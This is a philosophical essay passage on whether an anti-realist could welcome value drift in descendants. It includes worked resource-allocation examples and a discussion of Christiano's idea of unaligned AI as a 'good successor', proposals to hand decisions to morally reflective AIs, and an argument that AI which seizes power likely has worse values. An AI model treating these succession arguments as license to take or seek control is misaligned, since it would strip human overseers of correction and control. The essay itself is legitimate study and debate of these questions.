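Carlsmith agrees that the examples are rather special, but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky thinks that if you began to alter an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. Grace's argument is better supported than Yudkowsky's for successors who learn from many examples, as children do. It is less reassuring over many generations, because small copying errors can add up until a value is lost. Even then, losing one value doesn't always ruin the rest. Temperance almost disappeared as a moral cause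 within a century, but few people now think its loss ruined everything else.

### A narrow target

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similarly gloomy view by a different argument. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in Forethought's Better Futures series, they argue that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the attainable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best ones. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small, distant island.

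In one model from the *Better Futures* series, the value of the future is the product of several factors, so a low score on any of them lowers the total. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series, considers what would follow if there were hundreds of factors. The average future might then have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a nearly perfect one. Even with just a hundred factors, a future that scored 63 per cent on each would have a total of 0.63¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰. That future would be fairly good in every respect, so anyone who finds it absurd to value it so low has a reason to doubt that so many goods multiply in this way.

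A narrow target would matter less if everyone eventually aimed at it, but Forethought argues that subjectivists shouldn't expect this. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, like the two agents Ryan described. They would also have to agree on what pleasure is and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. If no independent facts settle these questions, the preferences humans share are too vague to settle them, and two people would be extremely unlikely to aim at the same target.

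More sophisticated subjectivists judge outcomes by what they would want after ideal reflection. But people may reflect differently, giving more or less weight to their first intuitions, caring more or less about simplicity, and setting different limits on how far they are willing to move from their present values. Forethought thinks that present agreement is poor evidence that people would still agree after reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

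MacAskill reached his estimate of 5 to 10 per cent in stages. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments in the later essay, including those about trade, at first moved him closer to 10 per cent. These figures are rough judgements rather than calculations. They also include the possibility that some moral view is correct and that people will converge on it, so anti-realists can't adopt them without adjustment.

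Anti-realists may also find that more futures would satisfy their values than the essays suggest. Forethought reports that if beings with different preferences would almost never converge, MacAskill expects his own considered preferences to be closer to present-day common sense and less likely to concern what happens on a cosmic scale. If someone's wishes are modest, many different futures can fulfill nearly all of them.

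A low percentage can be misleading too. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a tiny fraction of the best attainable value need not be barren. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, yet most people would be delighted to leave such a world to their grandchildren.

### Dividing 100 units among three goods

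How much is lost when values differ depends on how the goods combine into overall value. Suppose descendants have 100 units of resources to divide among welfare, beauty and knowledge. Present people give these goods weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while descendants give them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Both groups combine the goods in the same way. Descendants choose the division that is best by their own weights, and we score it by present people's weights, as a share of the highest possible score.

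Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the units spent on each good, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ the weights. One possibility is that the worth of a division is a weighted sum of square roots:

*w*₁√*x*₁ + *w*₂√*x*₂ + *w*₃√*x*₃

If *y*₁ = √*x*₁ and so on, the budget becomes *y*₁² + *y*₂² + *y*₃² = 100. Each way of spending the whole budget is then a point on a sphere of radius 10, and its worth is highest when the point lies in the same direction from the centre as the weights. The best amounts are therefore in proportion to the squares of the weights. Present people would spend about 82 units on welfare and 9 each on beauty and knowledge, for a score of 6.63. Descendants spend 11 on welfare and 44 on each of the others. By present weights, that scores

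0.6 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 6.67 + 0.2 × 6.67 = 4.67,

which is 70 per cent of 6.63. In general, the share is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. To find it, multiply the matching weights together, add up the results (0.12 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.28), and divide by the lengths of the two sets (√0.44 × √0.36 = 0.398).

Another possibility is a plain weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃. The best choice is then to spend everything on the good with the highest weight, so present people would spend all 100 units on welfare and score 0.6 × 100 = 60. Descendants would spend everything on beauty, knowledge or a mixture of the two, which by present weights is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, or 33 per cent of the best score.

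The third possibility is a weighted product, in which we raise each amount to the power of its weight and multiply the results. An extra unit of a good then raises the logarithm of the product by about *w*/*x*. At the best division this figure is the same for all three goods, since otherwise moving a unit from one to another would help. The best amounts are therefore in proportion to the weights themselves. Present people would choose 60, 20 and 20, and descendants choose 20, 40 and 40. The share is

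(20/60)^0.6 × (40/20)^0.2 × (40/20)^0.2 ≈ 0.68.

The same calculations give the following shares for other descendants. In the last row, descendants give half their weight to roads, which we don't value for their own sake, and divide the other half among our three goods in the same proportions as we do.

| Descendants' weights for welfare, beauty and knowledge | Sum of square roots | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
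|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 70% | 33% | 68% |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, with 0.5 for roads | 55% | 0% | 50% |

With square roots, each good has diminishing returns. The first few units of beauty are worth more than the next few, and a shortage of one good doesn't spoil the others. This seems to fit someone who would like the future to contain some of everything, and for such a person value isn't fragile. Moving 0.05 of the weight away from welfare loses less than half of 1 per cent of the achievable value, because small changes near the best division make hardly any difference. Even descendants who ignore welfare altogether realise 43 per cent of that value, although this assumes that welfare can't fall below zero.

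Few people value things as the weighted sum assumes, with a unit of welfare always worth three units of beauty, however much there already is of either. They wouldn't give up the last painting in the world for slightly more welfare when there was already plenty. The weighted sum may suit someone who wants as much as possible of one kind of bliss and regards other kinds as inferior substitutes. For that person, most small differences in weights don't reduce the value realised, but a few reduce it greatly. In the clearest example of very similar rankings leading to very different futures, descendants with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 realise 100 per cent, while descendants with weights of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34 realise 33 per cent.

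The weighted product treats every good as indispensable, so without any welfare, no amount of beauty or knowledge is worth anything. This fits Yudkowsky's example of the mind that isn't conscious, since many people think a universe without experience would be worthless whatever else it contained. It fits beauty much less well, since most people would feel sorry for a happy and learned society that had no art, but would still think it better than an empty planet. Real values probably mix these forms, with most other goods adding to a total that consciousness multiplies.

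Adding a value, such as a love of roads, is a different kind of threat from losing one. The descendants in the last row still rank our three goods against one another exactly as we do, but they like roads more. If worth is a plain sum, they put all their resources into roads and leave nothing that we value. Wei Dai gives a similar example in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. An alien has all the values of a typical human being, plus a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium" that matters to him far more than the rest. While he can't do it, he is hard to tell apart from anyone else. If he passed his values on to a superintelligent machine, it would fill the universe with orgasmium, even though no human value was missing.

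Dai also suspects that most human values need few resources, and that only a few would leave us wanting more if we had a whole galaxy. If total worth is the sum of what each value contributes, successors who held only those few could give us almost everything we want. But if the values that need few resources multiply the others, successors would need to hold them too. A difference in values can also be harmless when wants are modest. Suppose a present person thinks that anything beyond ten units each of welfare, beauty and knowledge would add nothing. The descendants who spent 11, 44 and 44 units would then score 100 per cent.

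These percentages assume that we can measure how much better one future is than another, as well as rank them. Raising the weighted product to the fifth power leaves the ranking of divisions unchanged, but lowers the share for descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 from 68 to 15 per cent. We could use gambles to choose between such scales, as Voorhoeve did to score lives. If someone is indifferent between the descendants' division and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best division and a 30 per cent chance of a worthless future, the share for that person is 70 per cent. Someone who would refuse the gamble unless the chance of the best division was much higher thinks that descendants have lost less than the formula implies.

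### How hard descendants try

The table assumes that descendants carry out their plans perfectly. Suppose instead that those with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 do not plan and split the 100 units equally. By present weights they realise 87 per cent with square roots, 56 per cent with a plain sum and 86 per cent with a product. As their planning improves, these shares fall to 70, 33 and 68 per cent. Descendants with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 start from the same equal split, but better planning raises their shares to 93, 100 and 92 per cent. Greater skill therefore helps or hurts us depending on whether it moves descendants towards or away from the division we would have chosen.

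Grace doubts that real agents come close to perfect planning, because working out the best action in every situation takes more computation than anyone has. A machine made of very many simple rules might tidy a house very reliably without looking for a strange new way to do it. People also have goals that end. Someone who wants above all to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the game gathering resources to become a better player. Grace adds that if single-minded agents tend to do damage, their users have a reason to want less single-minded ones, though perhaps not a strong enough reason if the damage falls on other people.

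Human descendants will probably pursue their goals within limits at first. Road builders, for example, work long hours, but they go home at night and don't try to pave everything. It is harder to say what descendants would do after centuries of better technology, or in competition with others who pursued their goals without limit.

Premise (3), that people who aim at other things bring about less of what we value, therefore depends on how our goods combine, which differences arise and how hard descendants optimise. The descendants who changed their weights slightly and spent everything on welfare are an exception to the premise. The comparison is also with people who kept our values, who might not have divided their resources perfectly either. The loss is nearly total if descendants drop something that everything else depends on, or put all their resources into something we don't care about.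 If they still want some of everything we value and only care rather more about beauty than we do, they could follow their own values and still bring about most of what we value.

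## When an anti-realist could welcome value drift

If descendants whose values had drifted were richer, or more likely to survive, they might bring about more of what we value than descendants who had kept our values. An anti-realist could then be glad that values had changed, without thinking that the new values were truer.

### Aims, capacities and sharing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

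1. By present lights, the worth of a future is the worth of the objects of present values plus the value of sharing.
2. When values drift, people's aims, their capacities and the extent to which they share our values can all change together.
3. If the effects of these changes add up to more than zero, the future with drift ranks above the future without it.
4. So present values can favour some value drift.

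The baseline is the future that would have come without drift. Let O(*a*, *c*) be the worth of the objects of present values when descendants have aims *a* and capacities *c*. Suppose that without drift they would have aims *p* and capacities *c*, and that with drift they have aims *q* and capacities *c*′. The difference between the two futures is

[O(*q*, *c*) − O(*p*, *c*)] + [O(*q*, *c*′) − O(*q*, *c*)] + [S(*d*) − S(*n*)],

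where *d* is the future with drift and *n* the future without it. The brackets give, in order, the effect of the new aims alone, the effect of the new capacities in the hands of people with those aims, and the change in the value of sharing.

Each effect can be good or bad. New aims will usually be a loss for us, though they can help if the old aim was self-effacing. Sharing values with our descendants becomes more valuable if they drop a value that present people would rather not pass on. Greater capacities can do harm. For example, road builders with better machines might pave forests they used to go around.

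Capacities count in favour of drift only if people would have lacked them without it. A vaccine that would have been developed whatever people valued, for example, gives no reason to prefer the future with drift. But what people value often affects what they can do. Farmers who stop revering their ancestors' methods may try better crops, and people who become more curious may learn things that later make them rich.

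### How much richer descendants would have to be

In the example with welfare, beauty and knowledge, present people gave the three goods weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose descendants who keep these weights have 100 units of resources and divide them in the best way. We can calculate how many times as many resources descendants with other weights would need to do equally well by present people's standard.

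If worth is a weighted sum of square roots, descendants with *R* times the resources produce √*R* times the worth, because they divide their resources in the same proportions whatever the total. Descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 score 4.67 from 100 units, while people who share our weights score 6.63. The descendants break even when 4.67√*R* = 6.63, so *R* is about 2. With a weighted sum or a weighted product, *R* times the resources produces *R* times the worth, and the break-even values of *R* are 3 and about 1.5 respectively.

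| Descendants' weights for welfare, beauty and knowledge | Sum of square roots | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.15 times | 1 | 1.08 times |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 2 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 times | 3 times | Never |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, with 0.5 for roads | 3.3 times | Never | 2 times |

Diminishing returns reduce the loss from a difference in values, but they also make that loss harder to offset with wealth. With square-root returns, descendants who ignore welfare need five and a half times the resources to make up for it, because each extra unit of beauty or knowledge adds less than the one before. The table's "never" entries are cases where the descendants leave out something that everything else depends on, or spend everything on roads.

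These multiples are more reliable than percentages of value realised, because to find them we only have to judge when two futures are equally good, not how much better one is than another. For instance, raising the weighted product to the fifth power changes the percentages, but the descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would still break even at about 1.5 times the resources.

The figures leave out any value present people place on their descendants sharing their values. Suppose losing shared values subtracts 1 point on the square-root scale, and the same descendants have 300 units. The new aims subtract 1.97, the extra resources add 3.42, and the loss of sharing subtracts 1, so the future with drift is better by 0.45. The break-even point rises from 2 times the resources to about 2.7 times.

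The figures also assume that people who kept our values would act on them perfectly. If those people instead split their 100 units equally, descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would need only about 1.5 times as many units to match them with square roots, 1.7 times as many with a plain sum and 1.3 times as many with a product.

### If people with our values stagnate or die out

None of these multiples is very large by the standards of economic growth. Suppose people who keep our values have 100 units of resources every year. The descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 also start with 100, but they are more adventurous, and their resources grow by 1 per cent a year. With square roots, these descendants do worse than the people who keep our values for about 70 years and better in every year after that. By about year 135 they have made up for the earlier losses. Descendants who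 ignored welfare would need about 170 years before they did as well in any one year as the people who keep our values, and with a weighted product they never would.

Values can also affect whether a society survives. Villagers on the slopes of a volcano might love their valley so much that they would never leave it. If their grandchildren feel the same, they will stay even when the volcano begins to smoke, and they will die. If the grandchildren have come to care more about music than about the valley, they will move to the coast and live. Since lava buries the valley either way, a villager who loves both the valley and her grandchildren can prefer the future in which her grandchildren no longer love the valley.

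When survival is uncertain, we can multiply the worth of each future by its probability. Suppose extinction is worth nothing, and the descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 are certain to survive, while people who kept our values might not. Each group would have 100 units if it survived. With square roots, the descendants' future has the higher expected worth if the other group's chance of survival is below 70 per cent. The threshold is 33 per cent with a plain sum and 68 per cent with a product. But extinction may be worth more than nothing, because things we value, such as forests, can outlast us, and a future full of suffering would be worth less than nothing.

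### Shared values and the same capacities would be better still

The obvious reply is that descendants with both the extra resources and our values would do better than either group. With 300 units and our weights, they would score 11.5 on the square-root scale, compared with 8.1 for the descendants whose weights have changed. This drift is therefore still a loss compared with the best attainable future.

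But that future isn't always attainable. The villagers' love of the valley would have kept them there, so the grandchildren could not have had both the love and the escape. Someone can regret this and still be glad that they left. Where people can have both, welcoming the drift would be a mistake, and anyone who says that progress requires drift should explain why it can't happen without it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar view of artificial minds. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. He thinks building aligned AI is by far the most likely way to reach a good future, because people could then keep thinking about what they want before making irreversible decisions. If alignment proves too difficult, he thinks building an unaligned AI that would be a good successor is a plausible "Plan B".

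Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that what unaligned AIs did for their own reasons would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing to align them, but said that further thought could move his estimate to 0 or above 90 per cent.

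Christiano also distinguishes an AI whose preferences we would be glad to see satisfied from an AI that can suffer. A conscious paperclip maximizer might deserve kindness and still make terrible use of the galaxy. He fears that compassionate people will confuse the two, especially once companies can design AIs to seem sympathetic.

His argument that some unaligned AIs would be good successors starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to see the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, even if the Centaurians could do nothing in return. If we can't align AI, we are a little like people who reached a planet before some aliens did. He suggests that a "good cosmic citizen" might hand over control rather than risk extinction or an AI that nobody would be happy with.

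Christiano then offers a much stranger argument. He imagines a civilisation that builds its AI by simulating a planet until intelligent life evolves there, and then hands the real world to the simulated people. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world while keeping the old one. To prevent this, the simulators would test whether the simulated people would hand over control in their turn, and release only those who would. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we are not being tested now, which would give even selfish people a reason to be generous. He calls the idea "completely insane" and the method hopelessly impractical.

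An anti-realist could accept this reasoning because it depends on reciprocity, not on moral truth. But it makes handing over the world a kind of trade, in which we put up with strangers' values here so that somebody like us can flourish elsewhere. For people who doubt that such a trade is possible, the remaining reason to hand over the world is the golden rule, which is one of the present values of those who hold it.

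### Caring what people with other values want

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith develops the point about kindness without the simulations. Clippy is a nickname for an imagined AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. If humans and Clippy differ only in what they would like to fill the galaxies with, a human with enough power should kill anyone who gets in the way, just as Clippy would. Carlsmith thinks most people are nicer than that, because they give some intrinsic weight to what others want. He doesn't think they should weigh only what others want, partly because some people are sadists.

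Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Because they work hard and cooperate well, they become the most powerful group entirely by fair means, and make everyone else richer and healthier. Everybody ends up with plenty of room to live as they like, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a "catastrophic waste of potential". He also thinks it would be like losing a race to settle empty land, and very different from murder or theft, since nobody owned the galaxies.

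Niceness gives us only a limited reason to welcome drift. If we care whether descendants get what they want, it is good that the paperclip lovers get their paperclips, but it would have been equally good for descendants who kept our values to get what they wanted. Niceness therefore favours drift only if the new wants are easier to satisfy. For instance, the volcano villagers' grandchildren may be able to have all the music they want, whereas nobody could have given them the valley. Niceness mostly restricts what we may do to stop people whose values we dislike.

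Carlsmith agrees that niceness isn't enough. A society could respect everyone's rights and contain no love, joy, beauty or even consciousness. He thinks that, barring luck, these things will be plentiful only if there are agents who care about them and have the power to keep them going. That requirement may be too strong for joy, since someone can enjoy a warm bath without valuing enjoyment, but it fits love.

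### Whether welcome drift is drift at all

A commenter on Christiano's essay thought that good successors would have to share our values. The commenter pointed out that we can value another person's pleasure in something that would bore us, but we don't admire an agent whose only goal is to suffer. The commenter argued that if we would happily hand the universe to a simulated civilisation, it must be because we expect its values to be somewhat like ours, and concluded that an unaligned AI is valuable when "it is, in fact, aligned".

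Another commenter agreed, but noted that Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it is trying to do what the employer wants. The first commenter replied that what matters is what the AI actually does.

"Aligned" could therefore describe successors who try to please us, who care about the same things we do, or who do what we would rank highly. To welcome a future is to judge it good by our own values, but the people in it may not share those values. For example, they might spare a forest we value only because the ground is too wet to build on.

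Changing the circumstances can show whether people who agree on a result care about it for the same reason. Some descendants might leave a forest standing because they love it, and others because they have no use for the land. If somebody drains the ground, the first group will still protect the forest, while the second may cut it down. Anyone who says that both groups shared our values all along can't explain this difference, and has no reason to fear value drift, because they wouldn't count a change as drift if it turned out well.

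*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction for machines. Engineers could try to create artificial moral agents, which would share our values, or they could teach a system which values its actions should respect. Many researchers have chosen the second approach because the first is so difficult, technically and ethically.

The objection is right about some apparent examples of drift. Another participant in the discussion imagined cave dwellers who are horrified to learn that modern people have no caves or campfires, and who assume their descendants must be homeless and lonely. But houses provide better shelter, and people have found other places to meet. If the cave dwellers wanted shelter and company, their descendants still want the same things and get them by different means, so values have not drifted. The objection is also right about friendship and other goods that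 need a valuer.

### What could make a good result more than luck

People who don't aim at what we value might produce it only by accident. Like Ryan in the exchange with Barnett, Christiano expects little value from such accidents, even if the objects an AI wanted to make turned out to be conscious and enjoy themselves.

A small chance of disaster can outweigh a likely improvement. Suppose drift will probably lead to the descendants with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and three times the resources. If we leave aside whether they share our values, that is a gain of 1.45 on the square-root scale. Otherwise drift leads to people who produce nothing we value, a loss of 6.63. The expected change is positive only if the good result is more than 82 per cent likely. So to welcome drift in advance, we would need evidence about where it is likely to lead.

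*Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways an AI might come to hold values like ours without anyone putting them there. If there are objective moral truths, an AI might discover them as it might prove a theorem. An anti-realist can't rely on this, and an AI that followed the moral truth would do so whether or not people liked the result. Alternatively, an AI might adopt the values that evolved in humans, much as similar conditions can lead different species to similar traits. Anti-realists can accept this explanation, since it concerns only what causes minds to value things. Christiano likewise suspects that the worth of a civilisation doesn't depend on small details of its history, such as whether its planet was 10 per cent smaller than ours.

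Convergent evolution is better evidence about creatures that had to live together than about machines that companies train to do a job. It gives us most confidence in human descendants, who would have bodies and childhoods like ours. But even in humans, the kindness that evolved may be weak. In an online debate, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about the preferences of other agents, including weak ones. A participant replied that he greatly overestimated human kindness. Humans have included St Francis, who preached to animals, but also philosophers who thought animal suffering didn't matter and millions of ordinary people who went along with genocide.

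In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander expects even a paperclip-making AI to study physics, but thinks art and music might disappear if they come mostly from humans' wish to impress each other. He would more readily accept artificial successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He also wouldn't want them to take over by force. Most of these conditions concern things that people value today, and researchers could look for evidence of some of them before handing over any control.

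In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal: AIs would eventually make most important decisions, provided they had passed long tests and were willing to change their values after careful thought. If there are no moral facts, the AIs would look for a compromise among the views people would reach on reflection. For example, if half of humanity would come to favour the greatest total welfare, 30 per cent a second view of what makes a population good, and 20 per cent a third, these views would get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes in an imaginary parliament.

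Bentham's Bulldog gives two reasons why even someone attached to present values should accept this. First, the arrangement only has to be better than what would happen otherwise, which might include factory farming across the galaxy. Second, values will drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in. Unguided drift will tend towards whatever values spread best, so it is better to guide it through reflection.

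For an anti-realist, the case against locking in values is a weaker reason to welcome drift than the comparison with what would happen otherwise. Bentham's Bulldog asks us to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. That would be dreadful by our standards, but the Egyptians might have been delighted. An anti-realist therefore needs another reason to object to locking in our own values, such as valuing open-endedness or expecting to give up some of our values after learning more.

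Even if we have good reasons to be optimistic about new values, it matters how they come to power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will probably have better values, by human standards, than an average person, though their values are far more uncertain. But if an AI has seized power, we should expect its values to be worse than the average AI's, and perhaps worse than those of a human who did the same. Similarly, someone who expects most changes in values to be harmless should be less confident that a change is harmless if it spread through conquest or propaganda.

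### "Value deathism"

Robin Hanson, who prefers shared laws to shared values, once said that it was acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours do from our ancestors'. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also expected human values to keep changing. In *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov compared this attitude to the way people who believe they can't avoid dying persuade themselves that death is an illusion or a blessing. But whether something will happen is a separate question from whether it is good. Nesov thought gradual drift feels normal, although it would leave the future just as far from what we want as a sudden change would.

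Nesov is right that nobody should welcome drift merely because it is unavoidable. One commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that someone who longs to square the circle should stop wanting to once they learn it is impossible. That may be good advice about geometry, but a widower who knows that his wife can't come back isn't making a mistake if he still wishes she could.

However, Nesov judges drift by how good the future could have been. Another commenter parodied this by coining the term "ruler-of-the-universe deathism". The commenter would love to be undisputed ruler of the universe, but didn't expect to be and thought trying would do more harm than good. People can admit that a future falls short of their ideal and still be pleased with it.

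In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit makes a related charge against the belief that AI should replace humanity. Many people who are building powerful AI know the arguments that humans might lose control of it, but they also want to think of themselves as heroes. Believing that the machines deserve the future would be a relief to them. That motive is a good reason to distrust one's own enthusiasm for the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

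Judging the future by the later values would amount to giving up one's own. A forest lover does this if she approves of a world of astroturf because its inhabitants will think it superb, but not if she approves of a changed world because more forests survive there. If she isn't sure which she is doing, she can ask whether she would have approved before she heard that the change was inevitable.

*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gives an example of how easily someone could talk an anti-realist into changing her standard. A "forest successionist" asks a forest lover what she likes about forests. When she mentions the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves, he offers her plastic plants with more of each. A commenter who was friendlier to successors agreed that plastic would be worse, but described a different replacement, a forest of living trees the size of redwoods,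 with walkways high among the branches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. The forest lover might welcome that forest because of the love she already has, but to welcome the plastic one she would have to accept that the features she listed were all she cared about.

Another of Nesov's critics asked whether people are worse off for having gone through puberty, which gives them new desires. A boy of ten may find kissing disgusting and know that he will soon want to do it. If he looks forward to growing up because he will enjoy kissing, he is judging by a taste he doesn't have yet. But he may be willing to put up with the kissing because growing up will also bring things he already wants, such as being tall enough to play in goal and staying up as late as he likes.
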